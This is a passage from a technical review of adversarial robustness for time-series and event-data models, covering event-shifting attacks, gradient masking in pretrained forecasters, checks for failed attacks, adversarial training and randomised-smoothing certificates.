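| Transformer | 93.7% | 16.0% | 0.27% | 51.0% | 1.1% |

Each run has about 225 correctly classified recordings, so 0.15% is a single recording in one of the three runs. The recurrent model is thus barely affected by shifts of this size in general but very sensitive to shifts of particular events. A control that matched only the number of moved events could not have ruled out that the attack succeeded just by moving them further.

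Dipu and colleagues also tried a relaxed version of PGD, which adjusts fractional event counts and converts them back to whole events at the end. With 10% of events moved, it succeeded against a spiking convolutional network 84.5% of the time, compared with 81.6% for ranking by gradient. Ranking works much better here than on the intrusion data, perhaps because moving one event among thousands is a far smaller change than replacing one of 20 entries.

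### Stealth depends on who is looking

A model that counts events per window can't detect any of these shifts. Moving an event within its window subtracts 1 from one fine bin and adds 1 to another, so the window's total stays the same. In the earlier example, moving the event from 17 to 12 ms leaves the count for 10–20 ms at 1. Dipu and colleagues confirmed that a frame-based classifier gave bit-identical outputs for clean and attacked recordings. A detector that receives only the frames therefore can't flag attacked recordings more often than clean ones.

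This limit still leaves seven of every eight directions open to the attacker, because each window has eight fine counts and the only constraint is that their sum must not change.

The same shifts become visible when the windows change. With windows of 5–15 and 15–25 ms, the event that moved from 17 to 12 ms goes from the second window to the first. When Dipu and colleagues offset the windows by half their width, the attacked recordings' frame counts differed from the clean ones by a total of about 14% of the number of events. Calling the attack "stealthy" therefore means little without specifying which windows the observer uses.

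Attacks rank differently under other common definitions of stealth. The table compares three attacks on the spiking convolutional network, each of which moves about 10% of the events. The detector in the last column was trained only on clean recordings, and its threshold was meant to give false alarms on 5% of clean recordings.

| Attack | Success | Success with frames unchanged | Success without detection |
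|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts within windows | 81% | 81% | 80% |
| Unrestricted gradient shifts | 95% | 0% | 92% |
| Retiming attack by Yu and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 99% |

The detector did no better than chance against any of the three attacks, so evading it is weak evidence of stealth, even though the last column makes the attack with the strongest guarantee look the least stealthy. An attack can also shift events a long way in time while leaving the frames unchanged. The attack within windows moved events by about 180 ms on average in one training run, a long time for a sensor chosen for its precise timing.

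A defender could monitor the stream with several sets of windows. When the attack had to preserve the counts in three overlapping sets, the free directions fell to 62.5%, and its success rate against the spiking network dropped from 75% to 37% in one training run. The recurrent model remained almost as vulnerable. When the windows varied randomly, the original attack changed at least one count in about 97.5% of cases. Detecting such a change is harder in practice, because a real monitor has no clean copy of the stream for comparison. In a simulation with random window widths, a detector that used the actual widths recognised attacks almost perfectly, while one that assumed a fixed width did no better than guessing.

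## Telling a weak attack from a robust model

When an attack fails, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the attack missed the ones that do. Gradient attacks often miss them because of gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) defines this as when a network's gradients are not useful for finding adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine image-classifier defences from one conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. With attacks adapted to each defence, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Masking can also be an unintended result of a model's design, and several common designs for sequences are prone to it.

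### Six forecasters under PGD and SimBA

The study of pretrained forecasters by Zhang and colleagues contains a probable case. They froze the parameters of the released versions of six models (TimesFM, TimeMoE, UniTS, Moirai, Chronos and TabPFN-TS) and attacked their short-term forecasts on eight datasets, giving each model 128 readings as input. They ran 300 steps of PGD against four of the models. Against all six, they ran SimBA, a black-box attack that needs only the loss for each input it tries.

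SimBA searches along a fixed set of perpendicular directions, such as "change only reading 17". It picks an unused direction at random and takes a step of size $\alpha$ along it. If the loss doesn't rise, it tries the opposite step, and if that fails too, it leaves the input unchanged. Because the directions are perpendicular, $T$ accepted steps give a perturbation with an L2 norm of $\alpha\sqrt T$. Zhang and colleagues tried single readings, slow cosine waves and wavelets (short pulses of various lengths) as directions, and wavelets did the most damage.

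Their score is the relative error deviation (RED). For an untargeted attack it is

$$\mathrm{RED} = \frac{E_{\text{adv}}-E_{\text{clean}}}{E_{\text{clean}}+\eta},$$

where $E_{\text{clean}}$ and $E_{\text{adv}}$ are the forecast errors before and after the attack and $\eta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the attack doubled the error. For a targeted attack, both errors measure the distance to the target, and the numerator changes sign so that a high score still means success. The published algorithm takes the clean forecast as the reference for untargeted attacks, which would make $E_{\text{clean}}$ zero every time. The reported scores must use the true values instead, because one of them is negative.

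The table gives RED for two of the models, averaged over 16 budgets:

| Dataset | TimesFM, PGD | TimesFM, SimBA | TimeMoE, PGD | TimeMoE, SimBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle traffic | 27.45 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Cloud operations | 14.59 | 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Electricity | 27.25 | 1.45 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| ETT | 32.45 | 1.66 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Sales | 45.28 | 3.99 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Weather | 38.32 | 2.19 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
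| Solar power | 48.79 | 3.03 | 0.65 | 1.43 |
| US births | 30.28 | 3.16 | 0.81 | 1.60 |

On every dataset, SimBA did between 1.6 and about 10 times as much damage to TimeMoE as PGD did, despite having less information about the model. If PGD were the only attack tested, TimeMoE would rank as the most robust of the four models on five of the eight datasets. A white-box attacker can also run any black-box attack, so a white-box attack that does less damage than a black-box one has missed stronger perturbations it could have found. Carlini and colleagues call this pattern strong evidence of gradient masking.

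TimeMoE may be much more vulnerable than its SimBA scores suggest. On TimesFM, where PGD worked, SimBA did only 3% to 10% as much damage as PGD. The same may be true of Chronos and TabPFN-TS, which faced no gradient attack. Their SimBA scores (0.05 to 1.11 for Chronos and 0.52 to 2.50 for TabPFN-TS) can't be compared with TimesFM's PGD scores.

Zhang and colleagues also tried zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO), which estimates the gradient from queries. It moves one reading by a small amount $\mu$, divides the change in loss by $\mu$, and repeats this for every reading. ZOO was the weakest attack, but it had only 500 queries. With 128 readings, one full gradient takes at least 129 queries, so ZOO could compute only three gradients, compared with 300 for PGD.

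### Expert routing and binned inputs

TimeMoE is a mixture of experts, in which a gate sends each piece of the input to a few of many small networks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the gate disrupts the gradient. Suppose a gate uses expert A, which forecasts $5-x$, when a reading $x$ is below 1, and otherwise uses expert B, which always forecasts 8. At $x = 0.9$ the forecast is 4.1, and the attacker wants to raise it. The gradient comes from A alone and is negative, so a step of 0.2 lowers $x$ to 0.7 and raises the forecast only to 4.3. SimBA would try $x = 1.1$, where the gate switches to B and the forecast is 8.

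This explanation is plausible but unproven. Zhang and colleagues cite *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (2022) in support, but that paper argues that more experts make a model truly more robust, with a theoretical analysis limited to linear models. It also found that trained models' predictions stayed fairly stable when the choice of experts changed, but the masking explanation holds only if they jump. Routing also doesn't always stop PGD. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports that 50 steps of PGD cut the experts' accuracy to below 4% on small photographs.

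PGD's settings could be to blame instead. Zhang and colleagues report no random start, and without one the untargeted attack has no gradient to follow. Targeted attacks don't have that problem, but SimBA also beat PGD in targeted attacks on TimeMoE. For example, when the target was double the clean forecast, SimBA scored 0.38 and PGD scored −0.02. PGD's step size was small, but it was the same on TimesFM, where PGD still worked.

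To check whether routing caused PGD to trail SimBA, a tester could compute gradients with the experts' weights smoothed, so that every expert contributes, and then score the resulting attack on the real model. If PGD overtakes SimBA, routing was the cause. *Divided We Fall* (2025), which proposes a mixture of experts as a defence for images, similarly computes attack gradients through the gate and all the experts. It also checks that accuracy keeps falling as the attack budget and the number of steps grow.

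The obstacle is clearer with Chronos and TabPFN-TS, which sort readings into bins before the network processes them. A small change has no effect until a reading crosses the edge of a bin, so the gradient is zero. According to *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025), a Chronos bin is $30s/(B-1)$ wide, where $s$ is the scale of the window and $B$ is the number of bins. With a scale of 100 and 4,000 bins, that is about 0.75, or 15 of the PGD steps that Zhang and colleagues used. ZOO has the same problem if $\mu$ is much smaller than a bin.

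### A procedure for checking a failed attack

The checks below combine advice from Carlini's and Athalye's groups with advice from *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021), which provides automatic tests for common mistakes. The quick checks come first.

| Check | Result if the attack works | Warning sign | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute the gradient at several inputs | Non-zero, with a loss that changes little nearby | Zero gradient, or a loss that jumps about | Saturation, rounding or randomness in the model, or a badly chosen loss |
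| Raise the budget step by step | Damage never falls, and a classifier's accuracy reaches zero | Damage levels off early or falls | The search fails even where adversarial examples must exist |
| Double the steps and add ten or more random starts | Almost no change | More damage | The attack stopped early or got stuck |
| Try random noise of the same size | Less damage than the attack | As much damage or more | The gradient points in unhelpful directions |
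| Run a gradient-free attack | Less damage than the attack | More damage | Gradient masking |
| Transfer examples from a surrogate | Less damage than the attack | More damage | Gradient masking |

Passing every check doesn't prove that a model is robust, since a stronger attack may still exist. Carlini and colleagues warn that some completely ineffective defences would probably pass all the checks on their list.

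For the first check, Pintor and colleagues measure the loss at 100 random points very close to the input and call it unstable if it differs from the loss at the clean input by 10% or more on average. The formula divides by the loss at the clean input, which is zero when a forecaster is scored against its own clean forecast, so the tester needs to score it against the true values or a target instead.

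**Raising the budget.** An unlimited attacker can replace a classifier's input with an example of another class, so every attack should eventually succeed. A forecaster has no class to flip, but its normalisation can supply a reference point. TimesFM, TimeMoE, UniTS and Moirai all use reversible normalisation, which subtracts the window's mean and divides by its standard deviation, then undoes both steps on the forecast. Adding $c$ to every reading therefore adds exactly $c$ to the forecast. Suppose an attacker tosses a coin to decide whether to add or subtract $c$. If the clean forecast is wrong by $u$ at some step, the expected absolute error there becomes

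$$\tfrac12\big(|u+c|+|u-c|\big) = \max(|u|,\,c).$$

The average error after this attack is therefore at least $c$, for any $c$. If the average clean error is $e$, the expected RED is at least $c/e-1$. An attack that may change every reading by $c$ but scores below this bound is weaker than this one, which needs no gradients, queries or knowledge of the future.

This casts doubt on the results for UniTS. Zhang and colleagues consider the model relatively robust and attribute this to training on several tasks at once. On the electricity data, SimBA scored 0.00 against it, even though a quarter of the budget settings let the attacker change every reading. Unless those budgets were smaller than the model's ordinary error, simply shifting the whole window would have done more damage.

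A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the lower success of Lee and Myung's event-camera attack at larger budgets suggests that its search is weak.

Pintor and colleagues consider an attack unfinished if its last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss. They also found that PGD in four popular libraries, including Foolbox and ART, returned the last input it reached instead of the best one. Against a malware detector that processes programs as byte sequences, an attack with this flaw found and then discarded adversarial examples for 12% of the files.

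Some of the targeted results from Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar problem. An attacker who can't get closer to a target can always return the clean input, for a RED of 0. But PGD scored −3.76 on TimeMoE and −6.16 on UniTS when the target changed only the last quarter of the forecast. A score of −6.16 means the forecast ended about seven times as far from the target as it began. If the attack minimises squared error and the target adds a constant offset to that quarter, a step that lowers the squared error can at most double the average absolute error, so a mismatch between loss and score can't explain these results. SimBA accepts only steps that improve its objective, yet it scored −5.07 on UniTS. Something went wrong in the search or the scoring, so these results are poor evidence that forecasters resist local changes.

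Iterated attacks should also beat single-step ones. Galib and Bashyal (2023), in *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models*, tested three attacks on seven models and found FGSM, a single-step attack, the strongest. The iterated attacks are therefore worth checking, perhaps starting with the step size, which made PGD weaker than FGSM in Su and colleagues' forecasting tests.

Carlini and colleagues recommend trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per input. For the fairest comparison with a sign attack, each perturbation should move every reading up or down at random by the full budget. In a linear model with 96 equally weighted inputs, the best of 10,000 such patterns typically achieves about 39% of the largest possible shift. For a photograph with 150,528 values, it achieves about 1%. A working PGD attack should therefore beat the best random pattern by a factor of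 only two or three on a short window, compared with about a hundred on the photograph. For event data, the noise should also match the sizes of the attack's shifts, as in the control by Dipu and colleagues.

The best surrogate is as similar to the target as possible but lacks the component suspected of distorting the gradients. For TimeMoE, this could be an ordinary network without routing, trained to reproduce TimeMoE's forecasts. If adversarial examples made on the surrogate damage TimeMoE's forecasts more than PGD run directly on TimeMoE does, the direct gradients were misleading. The tester learns little if they do less damage, because attacks transfer weakly between forecasters and momentum has not reliably helped on sequences.

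The tester should rerun successful attacks through the full pipeline, since preprocessing can undo a change that fooled the bare network, and then combine the results input by input. The model is counted as robust on an input only if every attack fails there. If PGD succeeds on one half of the inputs and SimBA on the other, each attack has a success rate of 50%, but together they fool the model on every input. For a forecaster, the combined result is the largest error that any attack caused on each input.

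### What the error ratio hides

RED divides by the clean error, so it exaggerates the harm to accurate models, as Zhang and colleagues point out. On the US births data, SimBA raised the errors of TimesFM and TimeMoE by the same amount, roughly 0.06 of the average value. TimesFM's RED was 3.16 and TimeMoE's was 1.60 because their clean errors were 0.02 and 0.04. RED can also mislead across datasets. PGD's lowest RED on TimesFM was 14.59, for cloud operations, where the clean error was 0.91. The error there rose by about 13 times the average value, compared with about 0.6 times for US births, where RED was twice as high.

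Absolute errors can either confirm or overturn a ranking based on the ratio to clean error. *TS-Fault* (2026) tested 21 forecasters on structural faults in the data, not adversarial attacks. TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai did worst on both that ratio and the absolute error after the fault.

A second metric is useful only if its results could differ from the first's. Zhang and colleagues also report scores based on the continuous ranked probability score, which compares a whole predicted distribution with the true value, and find largely the same ranking. But for a single-number forecast, this metric equals the absolute error, so the two sets of scores for TimeMoE and UniTS are identical on all eight datasets.

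These problems affect how to interpret the study's other findings:

- **Context length.** Lengthening the input from 128 to 512 readings improved clean accuracy, but it raised the error under PGD more than sevenfold when the attacker could change half of the readings. Half of a longer window is also more readings, 256 instead of 64. To isolate the effect of context, a test would have to hold that number fixed.
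- **Model size.** Larger versions were generally more vulnerable to PGD, but SimBA showed no clear trend. The exception was TimesFM, whose smaller version was the more vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues suggest that extra parameters give the attacker more directions to exploit. Larger models may also have more useful gradients, or lower clean errors that inflate the ratio.
- **Position.** To find that the readings closest to the forecast were the most vulnerable, Zhang and colleagues ranked readings by the size of their gradients and counted how often each was among the top 25. Moirai was also sensitive at certain fixed positions, possibly because it groups readings into patches. This ranking depends on the gradients being informative. Changing blocks of readings directly and measuring the damage would be a safer test for a model like TimeMoE.
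- **Forecast horizon.** Short-term forecasts usually had higher RED scores than long-term ones. Long-term forecasts have larger clean errors, which lower the ratio even when the damage is the same.

### Saturated gates and vanishing gradients

Recurrent networks also mask gradients when their gates saturate. LSTM and GRU networks control their memory with gates, each of which applies a sigmoid function $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ to a weighted sum $a$. The sigmoid's derivative, $\sigma(a)(1-\sigma(a))$, is about 0.00005 at $a = 10$. At $a = 20$, single-precision arithmetic rounds $\sigma(a)$ to exactly 1, so the computed derivative is 0. A gradient that passes only through that gate disappears, although a larger change to the input might still close the gate. The final layer of a very confident classifier can saturate in the same way, and a loss based on the raw scores instead of the probabilities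 avoids this.

Long inputs make the problem worse. In a simple recurrent network with state $s_t = \tanh(Ux_t + Ws_{t-1})$, the gradient with respect to an early input contains one factor for every later step:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_n}\left(\prod_{t=i+1}^{n}\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial s_{t-1}}\right)\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial x_i}.$$

If each step of backpropagation shrinks the gradient by 10%, about 0.3% of it is left after 56 steps. Gong and Poellabauer (2017), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, described this problem for attacks on audio. They attacked WaveRNN, an LSTM network that recognises a speaker's gender, emotion or identity from six seconds of sound, or 96,000 values. The gradients for the first 60,000 values were close to zero. Their derivation bounds the factor at each step by 1 but omits the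 weights $W$, which can make the product of these factors grow, so the measured gradients are better evidence of the problem than the derivation.

A tiny gradient does not always indicate gradient masking. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, which is still informative if rounding hasn't corrupted it. The gradient may also be tiny because the network's output no longer depends on the start of a recording, in which case the network is robust to changes there. A tester can check this by replacing the early part with other audio. If the output changes, the network still uses that part and the gradient didn't reflect its influence.

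Gong and Poellabauer's remedy was a surrogate. They trained WaveCNN, which shares WaveRNN's design for the early layers but replaces the recurrent part with convolutions, and made adversarial examples on it with two steps of FGSM. The table shows the error rates before and after:

| Task | Perturbation budget | WaveCNN (surrogate) | WaveRNN (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.02 | 12% to 25% | 12% to 31% |
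| Emotion | 0.015 | 15% to 42.5% | 16% to 48% |
| Speaker | 0.032 | 29% to 44% | 31% to 62% |

Gong and Poellabauer's adversarial examples fooled the target, WaveRNN, even more often than the surrogate used to make them. This is unusual for transfer and suggests that WaveRNN may be sensitive to any noise of this size. Its error rate barely changed at small perturbation budgets, then rose abruptly. Gong and Poellabauer played recordings with equally strong white noise to human listeners, but they don't report the networks' error rates on those recordings. They also don't report an attack using WaveRNN's own gradients, so their results don't show how much the surrogate helped.

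Not every audio network has this problem. Pintor and colleagues attacked a convolutional network that recognised four spoken words with 99% accuracy. PGD reduced its accuracy to zero without triggering any of their warning signs. The accuracy was still zero after they converted the altered spectrograms back into sound and ran them through the network again.

### Smooth stand-ins for missing gradients

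When a component of the model has no useful derivative, the attacker can supply one. Athalye and colleagues run the real model forwards but replace that component with a smooth approximation when they compute gradients backwards, a method they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. If the component only rounds its input slightly, the approximation can be the identity function, whose derivative is 1. The real component should stay in the forward pass, because replacing it in both directions made the attack many times weaker against one image defence and useless against another.

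Chronos needs a slightly different stand-in, because each bin maps to an embedding rather than a rounded number. Interpolating between the embeddings of neighbouring bins would be a natural choice. Zhang and colleagues describe standard gradient attacks on such models as impractical, but an attack adapted this way is still possible and could change the ranking.

Sometimes the whole model lacks a gradient. For example, a common time-series classifier gives each series the label of its nearest training example under dynamic time warping. *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series* (2019) trains a student network to reproduce the classifier's predictions and uses the student's gradients to guide the attack.

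Neurons in spiking networks, which often process event-camera data, either fire or don't, so a gradient-based attack needs a smooth approximation of each one. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) compared seven approximations on image data and found that attack success differed greatly between the best and the worst, and that the worst varied between experiments. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) therefore tries several in turn until one succeeds, and warns that reusing the approximation from training can make a network look safer than it is. Some spiking networks learn from local signals sent through random connections, which makes even the approximate gradients misleading. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) computes gradients for these on a surrogate network.

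### Models that sample

A forecaster that draws random samples gives a different loss each time, so the attacker has to average the gradient over many draws, preferably with the reparameterisation estimator, which worked best for Dang-Nhu and colleagues.

Checking whether an attack succeeded can take far more samples than finding it. In a stock-trading test, 10,000 samples gave a confidence interval about 0.01 wide for the predicted return. The 50 samples used for each gradient would have given an interval about 0.14 wide. The attack aimed to push the return only 0.03 past the decision threshold, so a check with 50 samples would often have been wrong.

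Gradient-free attacks don't need derivatives, so they are practical for forecasters that can only be queried. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) describes one, DGA, that misleads forecasters based on language models. But Carlini and colleagues name randomised models as the most common kind on which gradient-free attacks fail. SimBA, for instance, compares the loss before and after each step, so on a model that samples its forecasts, it can accept a useless step or reject a good one by chance. Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing the random numbers first, confirming that the attack works, and then restoring the randomness gradually. If the attack fails even with the numbers fixed, the failure has another cause.

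## Training and certifying models against the adapted attacks

A tester who has found adversarial examples for a model can train the model on them. Mądry's group wrote this adversarial training as a min-max problem for images, and the formula also applies to sequences:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L\big(f_w(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $w$ stands for the model's parameters and $\mathcal S$ for the set of allowed perturbations. In each training step, an attack such as PGD first perturbs a batch of inputs to raise the loss. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed batch.

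The model therefore never trains on perturbations outside $\mathcal S$, or on those inside it that PGD misses. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, call adversarial training the most successful empirical defence to date. They add that when such a model withstands one attack, one usually cannot rule out that another would succeed.

### Point-process models trained on gradient attacks

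The reordering attack PERMTPP offers a good test of this limit, because PGD swaps events only by accident. Chakraborty and colleagues trained their transformer model on examples from PGD, MI-FGSM or RTS-D, then attacked the trained models. The table gives the mark accuracy under white-box attacks, in percent:

| Training examples | Taobao, no attack | Taobao, PGD | Taobao, PERMTPP | Health, no attack | Health, PGD | Health, PERMTPP |
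|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 43.70 | 18.43 | 9.21 | 63.68 | 63.63 | 42.64 |
| PGD | 46.31 | 42.00 | 18.56 | 64.37 | 64.39 | 40.80 |
| MI-FGSM | 46.53 | 42.12 | 19.94 | 64.36 | 64.39 | 53.67 |
| RTS-D | 47.09 | 43.97 | 21.12 | 64.34 | 64.36 | 49.14 |

On Taobao, PGD training raised accuracy by 23.6 points under PGD attacks but by only 9.4 under reordering attacks. A tester who used only PGD would conclude that an attacker can lower the trained model's accuracy by about 4 points, even though reordering lowers it by 28.

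On Health, the PGD-trained model kept 64.39% accuracy under PGD, only slightly more than the 63.63% of the model trained on clean data. PGD had almost no effect on the marks there, so training on its examples could do little to improve robustness. Reordering cut the PGD-trained model's accuracy to 40.80%, slightly below the 42.64% of the model without adversarial training.

MI-FGSM training gave 53.67% in the same test, 13 points more than PGD training, although the two attacks were about equally harmless to the original Health model. Because the training methods are so similar, part of this gap may be chance, and repeating the training with several random seeds would show how much.

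When the attacker computed the reordering on a surrogate model, PGD training raised accuracy on Taobao from 15.97% to 41.52% but lowered it on Health from 61.67% to 49.83%.

Chakraborty and colleagues also trained a model on PERMTPP examples and plotted the results for Taobao. Under the reordering attack, this model had the highest mark accuracy of the models compared. Its time error was about the same as that of a model trained on RTS-P, and lower when the attack was generated on a surrogate model. This test is the most favourable one for the defence because the model was trained on the same attack. PERMTPP never adds or deletes events, so the result does not show that the model resists false or missing events.

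The flaw in PERMTPP's distance term also affects this training. Because the term depends on the model's probability for the true mark, the objective as printed can reward the model for lowering that probability. Leaving the distance term out of the model's update fixes this.

### How noise leads to a proof

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in a stated set changes the output, whichever attack produces it. Randomised smoothing provides one for any classifier $f$ that the defender can run many times. The smoothed classifier adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input value and returns the class that $f$ chooses most often. If the top class has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other class at most $p_B$, Cohen and colleagues prove that the answer stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 norm below

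$$R = \frac\sigma2\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$ and $f$ classifies 90% of the noisy copies of a heartbeat recording as "normal" and 10% as "abnormal". Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28, the radius is 0.64. An attacker can change one reading by almost 0.64, or each of 96 readings by about 0.065, without changing the smoothed answer.

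The proof works because a perturbation only moves the centre of the noise, so the distributions of noisy copies before and after the attack largely overlap. This overlap limits how much the attack can change the class probabilities. In the worst case, $f$ has a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. The probability of "normal" then falls from $\Phi(1.28)$ to $\Phi(1.28-\|\delta\|_2/0.5)$, which reaches one half when $\|\delta\|_2 = 0.64$.

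The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, which helps with two problems in adapting image attacks to time series. The defender can treat normalisation and padding as part of $f$ and add the noise to the raw signal, so the radius applies to the raw readings. The guarantee also holds for overlapping windows. Even if a perturbation has to be consistent along the series, a window's prediction won't change as long as the perturbation within that window is smaller than $R$.

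The defender has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p_A$ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about $2.46\sigma$. More noise raises that limit but obscures the signal. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy fell from 67% with $\sigma = 0.25$ to 44% with $\sigma = 1$.

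Cohen and colleagues also prove that their guarantee cannot cover a larger set without more information about $f$, because for any perturbation longer than $R$, some classifier with the same probabilities would change its prediction. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes efforts to certify regions of other shapes.

### Smoothing a probabilistic forecast

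A certificate for a forecaster has to limit how far the forecast can move, because there is no class label to hold constant. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park et al., 2022) smooths a forecaster by drawing each possible future from a different noisy copy of the past. The paper's theorem bounds the average shift in the predicted distribution's quantiles per unit of perturbation, as the perturbation shrinks to zero. A corollary extends the result to perturbations of any size, with a looser constant.

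If the smoothed forecast is normal with standard deviation $s$, the theorem's limit is $s/\sigma$. With $s = 5$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.1 can therefore shift the quantiles by about 1 on average.

Yoon and colleagues tested DeepAR, a recurrent forecaster, against the attack by Dang-Nhu's group. They compared smoothing with noise training, which adds random noise to the training data without computing any attack. The table shows the error at the first forecast step, calculated as the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of true values. The budget limits the L2 norm of the attack's relative changes.

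| Dataset | Budget | Undefended | Smoothing | Noise training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 0 | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| | 0.6 | 0.178 | 0.154 | 0.064 | 0.063 |
| M4 (daily series) | 0 | 0.018 | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.028 |
| | 0.6 | 0.254 | 0.226 | 0.119 | 0.124 |
| Traffic | 0 | 0.146 | 0.196 | 0.149 | 0.186 |
| | 0.6 | 0.467 | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.356 |
| Electricity | 0 | 0.071 | 0.066 | 0.069 | 0.065 |
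| | 0.6 | 0.472 | 0.474 | 0.239 | 0.241 |

Noise training provided most of the protection, although only smoothing comes with a proof. Smoothing alone cut the error under attack by 11% to 13% on three datasets and didn't help on Electricity, where Yoon and colleagues used less noise. It also raised the clean error on Traffic by a third. At an attack budget of 1.0 on Traffic, even noise training lowered the error only from 0.561 to 0.548.

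Another of their tests is closer to an attack on a live feed because the attacker can falsify only the newest reading. Doubling that reading in the M4 data shifted the undefended model's later forecasts by 26.9%. A version of smoothing that adds noise to the new reading reduced the shift to 18.5%, and noise training reduced it to 9.7%. These figures measure consistency with the previous forecast, so a model that ignored all new data would score perfectly. When the new reading was genuine, smoothing increased the shift from 0.7% to 3.7%.

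### Adversarial training for several series at once

*Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* extended smoothing to models that forecast several related series and compared it with adversarial training. The paper's forecaster, DeepVAR, predicts ten series together, and the attacker may change each reading outside the target series by up to half the largest past value. The forecasting loss, measured over nine quantiles of the predicted distribution, rose by 20% on the Electricity dataset when the attacker changed one other series and by 102% when the attacker changed five.

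For the adversarial training, a trainable generator picks random series and perturbs them. Its parameters are adjusted to raise the forecaster's squared error, and then the forecaster's parameters are adjusted to raise the likelihood of the true future. The generator doesn't know which series the test attack will target or how many it will change. The table compares the losses without an attack and when PGD can change every series except the targets:

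| Dataset | Attack | Undefended | Noise training | Smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | No | 0.228 | 0.157 | 0.153 | 0.184 |
| | Yes | 0.464 | 0.406 | 0.424 | 0.197 |
| Electricity | No | 0.285 | 0.229 | 0.218 | 0.215 |
| | Yes | 0.828 | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.750 |
| Taxi rides | No | 1.214 | 1.214 | 1.257 | 1.045 |
| | Yes | 2.561 | 2.553 | 2.542 | 2.237 |
| Wikipedia views | No | 0.165 | 0.087 | 0.080 | 0.233 |
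| | Yes | 0.628 | 0.436 | 0.445 | 0.219 |

Adversarial training did best under attack on all four datasets, by a wide margin on Traffic and Wikipedia. On Wikipedia it also raised the loss on unperturbed data by 42%.

The small gain on Electricity depends on the metric. Adversarial training lowered the quantile loss under attack, but the average percentage error of the point forecast rose from 101% to 125%. A forecaster trained to maximize likelihood can adapt to attacks by widening its predicted distribution, which covers more outcomes without improving the point forecast.

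The random sparse attack, RTS-P, casts further doubt on the Electricity results. When the attack could change three series, the adversarially trained forecaster had a loss of 0.81, worse than the undefended forecaster's 0.72. When it could change five, the adversarially trained forecaster's loss fell to 0.53. A larger budget should never weaken an attack, so either the search missed stronger perturbations or the measurements were noisy, and the published error bars are wide.

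The smoothing certificate gives no useful guarantee against any of these attacks. It bounds the gap between the predicted cumulative distributions before and after an attack by $\sqrt d\,\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$, where $d$ is the number of series. With $d = 10$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the bound reaches 1 at a perturbation norm of about 0.03, and beyond that it is uninformative because the gap can never exceed 1. A direct calculation replaces the unnecessary factor $\sqrt d$ with about 0.4. The bound then reaches 1 at a norm of 0.25, still far below the relative norm of 4.9 produced by changing all 96 readings of one series by 50%.

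Both forecasting papers tested recurrent models, so their figures may not apply to the large pretrained forecasters that Zhang's group later attacked. More recently, researchers have tried to base certificates on a measure better suited to time series than the L2 norm.

### A guarantee under dynamic time warping

In May 2026, Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, presented a certificate for DTW, which discounts shifts in time. It applies to anomaly detectors, which give each window a score and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The method has three steps:

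1. Add Gaussian noise to 1,000 copies of the window and use the median score for the decision.
2. Calculate the L2 radius $r$ within which the median cannot cross the threshold. If 90% of the noisy copies score above the threshold and $\sigma = 0.5$, then $r$ is about 0.64.
3. Convert $r$ into a DTW radius $e$.

The conversion uses an envelope around the series. At each time, the envelope runs from the lowest to the highest reading within $w$ steps, where $w$ is the furthest that DTW may shift a reading. A new value inside the envelope might match a neighbouring reading at little or no cost, so only the part outside is certain to add to the DTW distance. Let $\Delta_i$ be the largest distance from reading $x_i$ to an edge of its envelope, $M$ the largest $\Delta_i$, and $R_{\text{env}} = \sqrt{\sum_i\Delta_i^2}$. According to the theorem, the decision is safe within a DTW distance of

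$$e = \sqrt{M^2+r^2-R_{\text{env}}^2}-M\quad\text{if } r>R_{\text{env}},\qquad e=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

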